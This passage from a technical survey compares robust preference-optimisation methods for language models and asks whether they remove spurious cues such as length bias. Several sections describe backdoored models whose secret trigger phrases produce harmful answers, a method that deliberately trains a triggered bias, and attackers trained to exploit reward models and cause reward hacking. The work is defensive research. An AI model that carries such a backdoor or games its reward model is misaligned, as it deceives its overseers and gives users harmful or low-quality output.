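Here *z* is a training example, and the penalty is large if small changes to *z* would change the loss a lot. Text cannot change by tiny amounts, so in practice the gradient has to be taken with respect to a numerical representation of it. The penalty discourages sensitivity to all changes, without distinguishing style from correctness. It also requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers had the resources to use only KLDPO on their 8-billion-parameter model.

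The robust methods also have a weaker guarantee on estimation error. For log-linear policies, they prove that the error of both methods shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where *n* is the number of pairs, while their bound for DPO shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods, compared with four times for DPO. Whether a better analysis could close the gap is an open question.

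In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it as the reward shifted towards anger. DPO performed best near the training conditions but got worse as the reward changed, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly stable. Of these DRO studies, this comes closest to reversing a cue, but the experiment changed what counted as a good response, whereas a cue test keeps that fixed and changes only its correlation with the cue.

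They also trained Llama models on a reward model's preferences and tested them on public benchmarks. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and multi-step reasoning (MuSR).

| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
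| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The larger DPO model's mathematics score was oddly low, at 0.03. DPO may have damaged the model, in which case KLDPO's advantage comes partly from doing less damage. Scores from before training would settle this, but the comparison does not include any. It also does not show whether the models relied less on any particular cue.

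### When only the label may vary

An adversary who can change everything may focus on prompts and responses that nobody will ever see. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore keep the prompts and responses fixed. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets only the preference probability vary. It starts from a graded label *q*, the estimated probability that response 1 beats response 2, which might come from several annotators' votes or a judge's repeated verdicts. The adversary can choose any probability *p* with

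$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

The worst-case value of *q* has a simple formula. The adversary shifts *q* by $\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$, down if the policy prefers response 1 and up if it prefers response 2, stopping at 0 or 1. DPO-PRO then trains on the altered probability, which adds almost no computation.

With ρ = 0.1 and *q* = 0.7, the target margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. With *q* = 0.6 it falls to zero, because the adversary can make either response more likely to win. At this setting, any preference between about 35 and 65 per cent becomes a tie. DPO-PRO could therefore remove a weak preference for bold text or lists, if the graded labels show how weak it is. A strong preference would remain. So would the cues in pairs labelled by the model-size rule, because those labels are always 0 or 1, and DPO-PRO leaves such labels unchanged, which makes it identical to DPO on those pairs.

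Kim and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback with a small Phi-3 model and label flips at three rates. These are the win rates according to an AI judge, GPT-4o mini:

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO led only when most labels were wrong. The training signal then points the wrong way on average, so learning less from it helps. A reward model also gave DPO-PRO the highest win rate when no labels were flipped, but it too rated Dr. DPO above DPO-PRO when 30 per cent were flipped.

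A second task bears more directly on spurious cues. Kim and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to write scoring rules that decide whom health workers should call in an Indian maternal health programme. When asked to favour young and elderly women, the DPO model also awarded points for low education and low income. The DPO-PRO model added points for low education but not for low income. The researchers attribute DPO's extra criteria to spurious correlations in noisy preferences. That is plausible, but they show only two examples and didn't vary the correlation. The win rates on this task are also hard to interpret, because DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3 per cent with clean labels to 63.9 per cent with 30 per cent of labels flipped, while DPO's fell from 55.0 to 45.0 per cent.

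### Groups in which the cue fails

Group robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the adversary less freedom. Xu and colleagues describe it as calculating a separate DPO loss for each of several preference datasets and training against the worst weighting of those losses. It is meant to serve people with differing preferences, but it could also discourage reliance on a cue if the groups are suitable.

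Suppose a policy can use only length, and the longer response wins 90 per cent of pairs in group A and 30 per cent in group B. If A supplies nine tenths of the data, the longer response wins 84 per cent of all pairs, and DPO gives the longer response a margin of 1.66. The average loss is then 0.34 in group A and 1.34 in group B. Group-robust training reduces the larger loss until the margin is zero, where both groups have a loss of 0.69 and the policy favours neither longer nor shorter responses.

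If the longer response instead wins 60 per cent of pairs in group B, that group still has the larger loss, but its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. Training stops there, so the policy still prefers longer responses. Reweighting the groups can't remove this preference if every group favours the cue. A developer therefore needs at least one group that doesn't, and grouping annotators by country or prompts by subject may not provide one.

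The developer could create such a group by collecting every pair in which the shorter response won. This requires no new data, but someone has to identify the cue first. The group would also include any pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response by mistake, and the worst-case weighting would give those mistakes more influence.

### Learning a bias in order to subtract it

Afzali and colleagues propose content-aware noise-resilient preference optimisation (CNRPO), which treats the labels as a mixture in which most follow people's true preferences and a share follows each named bias, such as a taste for longer responses. The developer doesn't need to know the shares, but has to name each bias and provide a small auxiliary dataset in which it is common.

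CNRPO treats the biases as secondary objectives and trains in two stages. In the first, it uses DPO on the auxiliary data, with a special trigger phrase added to each prompt. The model learns to show the bias when it sees the trigger, much as a model with a planted backdoor would. In the second stage, it trains on the main dataset with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CNRPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\gamma\, h_\theta(x) - \beta\, h_{\text{ref}}(x) + \alpha\, h_\theta(x+t)\big)$$

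Here *h* is the log of the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, *t* is the trigger, and γ, β and α are hyperparameters. Each update treats the last term as a constant. If γ = β, the first two terms are the ordinary DPO margin. The last term then works like the length term in R-DPO, so the policy learns less from pairs in which its biased version would also have favoured the chosen response.

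In the experiment with 30 per cent planted length bias, CNRPO's answers averaged 363 tokens, against 407 for DPO. GPT-4 preferred CNRPO's answers to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 48.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.2 per cent for DPO's and 57.0 per cent for rDPO's. rDPO also wrote the longest answers, so its lead may partly reflect GPT-4's bias towards long answers. In a second experiment, the researchers flipped labels to mark harmful responses as preferred. CNRPO had the lowest harmfulness scores at all three noise levels. With 10 per cent of labels affected, it scored 2.72, against 3.64 for DPO. It also reduced length bias and harmfulness when the two occurred together.

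These tests are closer to the problem of spurious cues than tests with randomly flipped labels, because the planted labels are all biased in the same direction and the researchers measured the resulting behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the policies still ranked responses correctly when the cue was reversed. The auxiliary data also showed exactly the bias they had planted, and such data would be hard to obtain for a bias that arose naturally. Subtracting everything the length examples have in common may also remove useful detail.

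DPO-COV, a 2025 method, handles corrupted labels, over-optimisation and verbosity together. Verbosity is again a cue known in advance, so combining the three remedies would not help with an unsuspected cue such as the invented web links that Goodfire found.

### Adjusting for circumstances

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, look for the source of bias in how the data were collected. A confounder is something that influences both the text in a pair and which response is preferred. In HH, annotators were told sometimes to look for helpful responses and sometimes for harmless ones, and this instruction affected both their prompts and their choices. In SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, the confounder is the forum, since each of the 18 forums has its own style and tastes.

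Their method, Causal DPO, uses a standard formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment. If *u* is the confounder and *L* the label, then

$$P(L \mid do(x,y_1,y_2)) = \sum_u P(L\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u)$$

The left side is the expected verdict when the prompt and responses are assigned independently of the circumstances. The formula is valid only if *u* includes every confounder. To apply it, the researchers insert each possible value of *u* into the prompt, calculate the DPO loss for each and average the results. This doubles the computation on HH. On SHP they sample four of the 18 forums for each batch.

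The procedure doesn't quite match the formula, which requires the label that people in each circumstance would have given the pair. When the algorithm, as described, inserts the name of a science forum into a pair from a history forum, the pair keeps its original label. The inserted name therefore carries no information about the label, so the policy most easily learns to ignore it. Any benefit may come from this extra variation in the prompts.

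Even perfect adjustment for confounders would leave many spurious cues in place, because length and formatting are properties of the responses, not circumstances that precede them. If annotators choose a response because it is longer, its length caused the verdict, and the adjustment formula keeps that effect. Adjustment can help only when a cue predicts the label because of the setting, for instance if one forum attracts both long answers and generous voters.

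Causal DPO ranked more test pairs correctly than DPO for all three small models on both datasets. With Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 58.6 to 64.5 per cent on SHP and from 60.2 to 62.9 per cent on HH. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of only 256 pairs, so the larger of these gains would be 15 pairs. Win rates improved in five of six comparisons, by at most 2.2 points, and fell in the other. Both measures used held-out data with the same distribution of confounders as the training data. Le and colleagues did not train on some forums and test on others, or reverse any cue, although they argue that adjustment should help most when such conditions change.

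## Adversarial perturbation and latent-space regularisation

Unlike reweighting, an adversary that changes the training examples could weaken even a cue that marks the winner in every pair, because it can create cases that the dataset lacks. Researchers first developed this approach, adversarial training, for image classifiers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, give its standard form as a min-max problem:

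$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{T}(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step searches an allowed set $\mathcal{T}(x)$ for the change δ to the input *x* that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the model $f_\theta$ to lower that loss. Unlike the attacks in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, which change the labels, this method keeps the label *y* fixed, so it works only if no allowed change alters the right answer. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a change too small to see, but it is much harder to say which changes to a text leave the right answer the same.

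### Why the allowed changes matter

The log-linear theory shows how much depends on the allowed set. Suppose the adversary can shift the feature difference Δφ between two responses by any vector of length up to ε. The worst such shift lowers the margin from *m* to

$$m - \beta\varepsilon\,\lVert\tilde\theta\rVert$$

which penalises all the weights, core and spurious. If the adversary can shift only the spurious features, the margin falls to $m - \beta\varepsilon\lVert\tilde\theta_s\rVert$, which penalises only the cues, as ties do.

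With ε = 0.1, the first row of the earlier two-feature example gives these linearised weights:

| What the adversary can shift | Cue weight | Core weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary DPO) | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Any combination of features | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| The cue only | 0.04 | 0.78 |

The unrestricted adversary reduces the core feature's weight by a fifth but leaves the cue's weight unchanged, so the policy relies more on the cue relative to the core feature. A penalty on the size of all the weights tends to spread them over correlated features. The restricted adversary removes most of the cue's weight.

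Adversarial perturbations of a language model are often applied to its internal activations, which may have 4,096 dimensions. A random shift of length 1 typically moves the activations only about 1/64 along any one direction, such as one that represents length. A worst-case shift follows the direction to which the margin is most sensitive, which need not be one that represents length or formatting. To get the result in the last row, a developer has to find a direction that represents the cue and carries no information about quality.

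### Rewording the prompt

Wang and colleagues change the prompt and keep both responses and their label. A second language model, the attacker, writes eight versions of each prompt. Each version *x′* gets the score

$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')} \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x')}$$

With α = 1, this score is the negative of the DPO margin divided by β. A high score means the new prompt makes the policy favour the rejected response. The highest-scoring version of the prompt replaces the original, and the policy trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. The attacker also trains with DPO, towards the highest-scoring version and away from the lowest, so its prompts adapt as the policy improves. In the experiments, α = 0.2 worked best.

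The researchers trained Mistral 7B on the harmlessness part of HH. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Original model | DPO | Attacker not trained | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness win rate against the original | 50.0 | 71.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Direct harmful requests that succeeded | 56.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20.0 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 40.9 |

The win rates come from only 60 prompts, so the full method's lead over DPO is seven prompts, and training the attacker accounts for two of them. The fall in successful attacks is clearer evidence, but the model also refused twice as many harmless requests as before training. One possible reason is that the attacker's score doesn't reflect whether a reworded request is still harmful. If the rewording makes a request harmless, the old label still trains the policy to refuse it. *Safety Alignment of LMs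 via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacker and a defender on freshly generated responses, includes a faithfulness judge, presumably to keep each attack close to the original request.

Rewording the prompt does little about cues in the responses. It doesn't change the length of the chosen response, so a policy that gives long answers a fixed bonus still gives them the same bonus. The method could weaken the effect of a cue in the prompt if the attacker happens to vary that cue.

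### Shifting hidden activations

An attacker that writes text can try only so many prompts. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead add a vector δ to the model's hidden activations. They limit its length, apply it in four layers at once, and change only the activations at the prompt's tokens. With DPO, the adversary minimises the loss for the swapped label, and the policy then trains on the correct one:

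$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\sigma\big(-m(\delta)\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; -\log\sigma\big(m(\delta^{*})\big)$$

The swapped-label loss falls as the margin falls, so for a single pair the optimal adversarial shift is the one that gives the lowest margin.

The researchers tested this on five models with backdoors. Each model behaved safely until a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, and then gave harmful answers. They trained the models on HH without the secret phrases, and used a reward model to score the safety of answers to prompts that contained the phrases. For four of the models, average scores ranged from −12.9 to −4.6 before training, from −8.7 to −1.3 after ordinary DPO, and from 0.0 to 2.8 after DPO with activation shifts. In the fifth model, ordinary DPO strengthened the backdoor. On prompts without the secret phrase, models trained with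 the two methods usually scored about the same.

A secret phrase is much like a planted cue, and the researchers measured behaviour with and without it, so this experiment is the closest one here to a test of spurious reliance. But they knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for. A length bias has no equivalent of a harmful answer, so the adversary's target would be the rejected response. If chosen responses are usually longer, the adversary would push the policy towards shorter ones, and training would teach it to keep preferring longer ones despite the perturbations, which could strengthen the bias.

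The method is also hard to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the shift. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, try to keep the prompt's meaning fixed while they shift its activations. They found that the rewording a model handles worst tends to lie far from the original prompt in its hidden layers. The distance had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in answer quality. Their adversary therefore looks for the largest shift that hardly changes the model's loss on a good answer:

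$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lvert J_\delta - J_0\rvert \le \varepsilon$$

$J_0$ and $J_\delta$ are the losses without and with the shift. The model then trains to give the good answer despite the shift. The adversary maximises distance rather than loss, so this isn't strictly a min-max problem. The constraint is only a rough test of meaning, because two different questions can make the same answer equally likely.

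Fu and Barez use these shifts during supervised fine-tuning and then run ordinary DPO. They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 requests with ten rewordings each. The average win rate was 31.5 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO. The method was meant to improve the win rate on the worst rewording of each request, but that rose only from 4.8 to 5.1 per cent. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and a bias towards longer or better-formatted ones might explain part of the higher average.

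### Changing an image

Models that accept images come closer to the original setting of adversarial training. In *Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025), the adversary changes the pixels slightly to make a harmful response more likely. The policy then trains on the changed image $x_I + \delta^{*}$ and the unchanged text $x_T$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_I+\delta^{*},x_T)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_w\mid x_I,x_T)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_I+\delta^{*},x_T)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_l\mid x_I,x_T)}\right)$$

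The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}$ receives the original image, but it has already been trained with supervision to answer altered images safely. The researchers tested the two parts separately and also tried shifting activations instead of pixels. In the results below for LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, the first two columns give the percentage of successful attacks and the last gives a general benchmark score.

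| Training | Specially altered images | Attacks in the text | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 42.0 | 29.9 |
| DPO | 33.0 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| Adversarial loss only, pixels | 8.5 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
| Adversarial loss only, activations | 31.5 | 14.9 | 28.9 |
| Adversarial reference only, pixels | 1.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Both, pixels | 0.5 | 0.2 | 24.2 |

The reference model accounted for most of the protection and most of the loss in general ability. Changing the DPO loss helped against altered images when the adversary changed pixels, but hardly at all when it shifted activations. The activation version did worse than ordinary DPO against text attacks, and Weng and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to particular activation patterns.

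Changes too small to see can hardly affect which response is better, so this method is better than the others at meeting the requirement that quality stay the same. But the text of both responses also stays the same, so their length and formatting predict the label as well as before.

### Finding responses that fool a reward model

An adversary that writes new responses can vary those cues. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a language model to exploit a reward model $R_1$. A second reward model, $R_2$, helps to identify bad responses. The attacker's reward is

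$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold *T*(*x*) is the average $R_1$ score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and the constant *C* makes any response below the threshold rank lower than any response above it. The attacker therefore looks for responses that $R_1$ scores above average and $R_2$ scores very low. The researchers keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly and pair each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response that $R_1$ scores above average. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

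The attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. Some high-scoring responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. With the retrained reward models, reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

This attack is good at finding mistakes that only one of the two reward models makes, but it can miss mistakes they share. If both models give length the same bonus *w*, extra length changes the attacker's reward by (1 − λ)*w*. The researchers usually set λ above 1, so extra length would lower that reward. In their simulations, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, so both should have learned any strong cue in that data.

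Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. In a simulation that used a "gold" reward model as the standard of quality, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 for the attacker's responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Most people would notice random text in an answer, but disagreement would not flag a slightly padded answer, which is an ordinary response.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model's own scores to guide the search, so they don't need a prior list of the attributes that affect preferences. The search also preserves the preference class, so a good response should stay good while its score falls, which is closer to what removing a cue requires. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies adversarial training to both search models and reward models,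 and reports less reward hacking. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* extends adversarial training to models that check each step of a solution.

Bukharin and colleagues tested their reward models with reinforcement learning, but a developer could also use such a model to rank pairs for DPO, as Mistral did with its own reward model.

### Perturbing the output layer

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the model's weights instead of its data. It looks for parameters where the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them:

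$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* applies this to likelihood displacement, which *Suan* calls a structural artefact of the gradients in DPO and similar losses. Ordinary SAM nearly doubles training time. The variant in the paper, logits-SAM, changes only the weights *W* of the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into scores for each possible next word:

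$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logits-SAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\left(W + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\lVert\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\rVert},\; \theta\right)$$

Here θ stands for the other weights. This adds only 2 to 3 per cent to training time.

The theory treats the output layer as a classifier and follows its error, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct word. To a good approximation, a step with learning rate η changes the part of the error along direction *k* from $e_k$ to

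$$\big(1 - \eta\mu\,[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\lambda_k^2]\big)\,e_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, μ is the squared length of the final activations and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled ρ. Pushing down a rejected response acts like a negative learning rate, so the error grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is high. SAM slows this growth if $\tilde\rho$ is negative too. With ημ = −0.1 and $\lambda_k$ = 0.5, the error grows by 5 per cent per step without SAM and by 4 per cent with $\tilde\rho$ = −0.4. Ordinary DPO code already puts the minus sign in the loss, so in practice ρ is positive.

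In two experiments with real models, SAM made chosen responses more likely and slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones. For Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 19.0 to 23.1 per cent, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 13.1 to 13.9. In a safety test of Gemma 2B like the one by Razin and colleagues, DPO lowered refusals of harmful requests from 72.3 to 70.8 per cent, while DPO with logits-SAM raised them to 75.4. Filtering the pairs by CHES score and then using logits-SAM raised refusals to 87.7 per cent. Results depend on ρ, and on Reddit summaries, setting it to 0.001 or 0.01 lowered the win rate against the dataset's chosen summaries from 34.8 per cent to below 30.

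There is little reason to expect these methods to remove a length bias. In the log-linear theory, perturbing the weights for one pair lowers its margin by βρ‖Δφ‖. Pairs whose responses differ most in their features therefore gain influence, whether the difference is in correctness or length. Logits-SAM improved accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but those pairs contain the same cues as the training data.

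### Keeping internal representations near the reference

DPO limits how far the policy's word probabilities can move from the reference model's. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, argue that this is a poor measure of changes in meaning. "Hi there" has little wording in common with "Good morning to you" but means almost the same, while it differs by one letter from "Hit there". Their method, GANPO, also keeps the policy's final-layer activations close to the reference model's:

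$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the distributions of those activations. Nobody can write these distributions down, so the researchers estimate the distance with a discriminator, a small network that tries to tell which model produced a given set of activations. It gives each set *h* a score *C*(*h*), and the distance is

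$$D = \log 4 + \max_C \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\log\sigma(C(h) - \bar C_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\log\sigma(\bar C_{\mathrm{ref}} - C(h))\big]\Big\}$$

with $\bar C_\theta$ and $\bar C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the average scores for the two models. If the discriminator can do no better than give everything the same score, *D* is zero. The discriminator and the policy train in turn, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older method for generating images.

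GANPO uses one discriminator for chosen responses and another for rejected ones. Each also learns to separate the policy's activations on one kind of response from the reference model's activations on the other kind, so it learns something about quality too. Jiang and colleagues considered using a stronger model as the anchor, but argue that the discriminators would then learn superficial differences in style. Curci and colleagues suspected the same problem in pairs from two fixed generators.

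The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average response lengths in characters after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8%, 1,668 | 32.3%, 2,041 |
| DPO with GANPO | 29.7%, 1,664 | 33.9%, 2,043 |
| SimPO | 36.0%, 1,740 | 48.3%, 1,836 |
| SimPO with GANPO | 36.7%, 1,745 | 50.5%, 1,834 |

The gains are consistent but small. A simple penalty on the distance between activations scored 27.0 per cent with Gemma, slightly below ordinary DPO, so the benefit depends on the discriminator. GANPO added about 4 to 5 per cent to DPO's training time and about 50 per cent to SimPO's with Gemma.

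To test robustness, the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the DPO model's accuracy at following precise instructions fell by nearly 20 per cent, while GANPO's fell less. GANPO's lead in win rate also grew at temperatures of 1 and above. These results are the paper's main evidence that regularising activations makes a model more robust than DPO's token-level regularisation alone does.

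In another test, Jiang and colleagues compared the discriminator with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, using a stronger reward model as the standard. On text sampled at a temperature of 1.5, the discriminator's scores correlated with the standard at 0.59 and the ordinary reward model's at 0.14. At 2.0, the correlations were 0.52 and −0.50. The discriminator is clearly more robust to this shift, but text sampled at such temperatures is often garbled, and a network trained to recognise the reference model's activations may just be good at detecting garbled text. The test doesn't show that the discriminator can distinguish a correct answer from a well-formatted wrong one.

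Jiang and colleagues also say that GANPO reduces reliance on length. DPO's win rate fell on longer answers, while GANPO's stayed higher on medium and long ones. But models trained with and without GANPO wrote answers of almost exactly the same length, so GANPO seems to have made long answers better rather than less common. A policy can also learn to write longer answers by changing only the output weights that set the probability of the stop token. This leaves its final activations unchanged, so the regulariser would not detect it. The regulariser also keeps the policy close to any bias the reference model already has, a limit the researchers acknowledge in more general terms.

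### What the experiments measured

| Work | What training changes or penalises | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts | Resistance to attack, false refusals, benchmarks |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Activations at the prompt | Safety with and without a secret phrase |
| Fu and Barez | Activations at the prompt | Win rates across rewordings |
| Weng and colleagues | Images or activations | Resistance to attack, benchmarks |
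| Bukharin and colleagues | Responses in reward-model data | Resistance to attack, steps before reward hacking |
| *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* | Output-layer weights | Likelihoods, win rates, refusals |
| Jiang and colleagues | Distance between final activations | Win rates, random sampling, benchmarks |

Of these, only the backdoor experiment measured spurious reliance by changing a known cue while keeping quality fixed. Moya and colleagues also did this in their work on ties, using hotels whose irrelevant details they could reverse. They point out that changes to the training examples can be combined with existing losses, so a developer could add ties to DPO with logits-SAM or GANPO and run the same test.
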